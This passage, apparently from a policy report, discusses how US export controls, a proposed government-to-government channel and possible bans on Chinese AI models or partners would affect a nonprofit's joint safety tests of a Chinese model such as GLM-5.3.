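For most joint tests, the real difficulty is uncertainty, which a BIS guidance note would address and which would be politically easier to issue than a change to the limits. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS to explain which kind of licence suits an evaluation and to guarantee a reply within a set time. BIS can already issue licences that last several years and cover repeated transfers to a named recipient. Such a licence would suit partners who plan to test each new GLM model, if they need one at all. A note on joint tests could also give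 examples of what is permitted, such as refusal scores and general prompting advice, and of what is not, such as unpublished exploits. It would not reassure a donor who is afraid of how Congress might react.

People who disagree about chip export controls support a government-run channel. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange testing methods, without bargaining over export controls. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tougher controls but does not think they rule out cooperation on safety. Loke and Casper propose a similar working group for open-weight models. Knight and Singer would bring in experts from outside government, including members of CnAISDA, and Sheehan would leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial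 meetings.

Officials in such a channel could compare how they run cyberattack tests without handing over the tests. The nonprofit would take part only if they invited it. If the US government allowed the work only through this channel, the nonprofit would lose the right to run even the refusal test on its own initiative, and the work would stop whenever the talks stopped.

A ban could apply to Chinese models or to Chinese partners. Remler opposes a hurried ban on the models, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and allies would see a ban as arbitrary without published evidence. He would test the models, set standards, and then restrict the models that fail, using a Commerce Department programme that can block foreign technology on security grounds. The department used the programme against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. A similar order against GLM-5.3 could stop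 American cloud companies from hosting it, so a nonprofit that rents their servers might need an exemption to test it.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) offers an alternative in which every model, American or Chinese, could have to pass safety tests to enter the market. Evaluators would have more work, but their private test questions would also become commercially valuable. Sharing those questions with a Chinese institute would be much riskier if Zhipu needed a good score to sell to Americans.

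A ban on Chinese partners, as in Senator Hawley's bill, would stop all three tests. The export rules already restrict the unpublished attack system in most cases, so the ban would mainly newly outlaw the refusal test and the ordinary questions, the two tests that give China the least.
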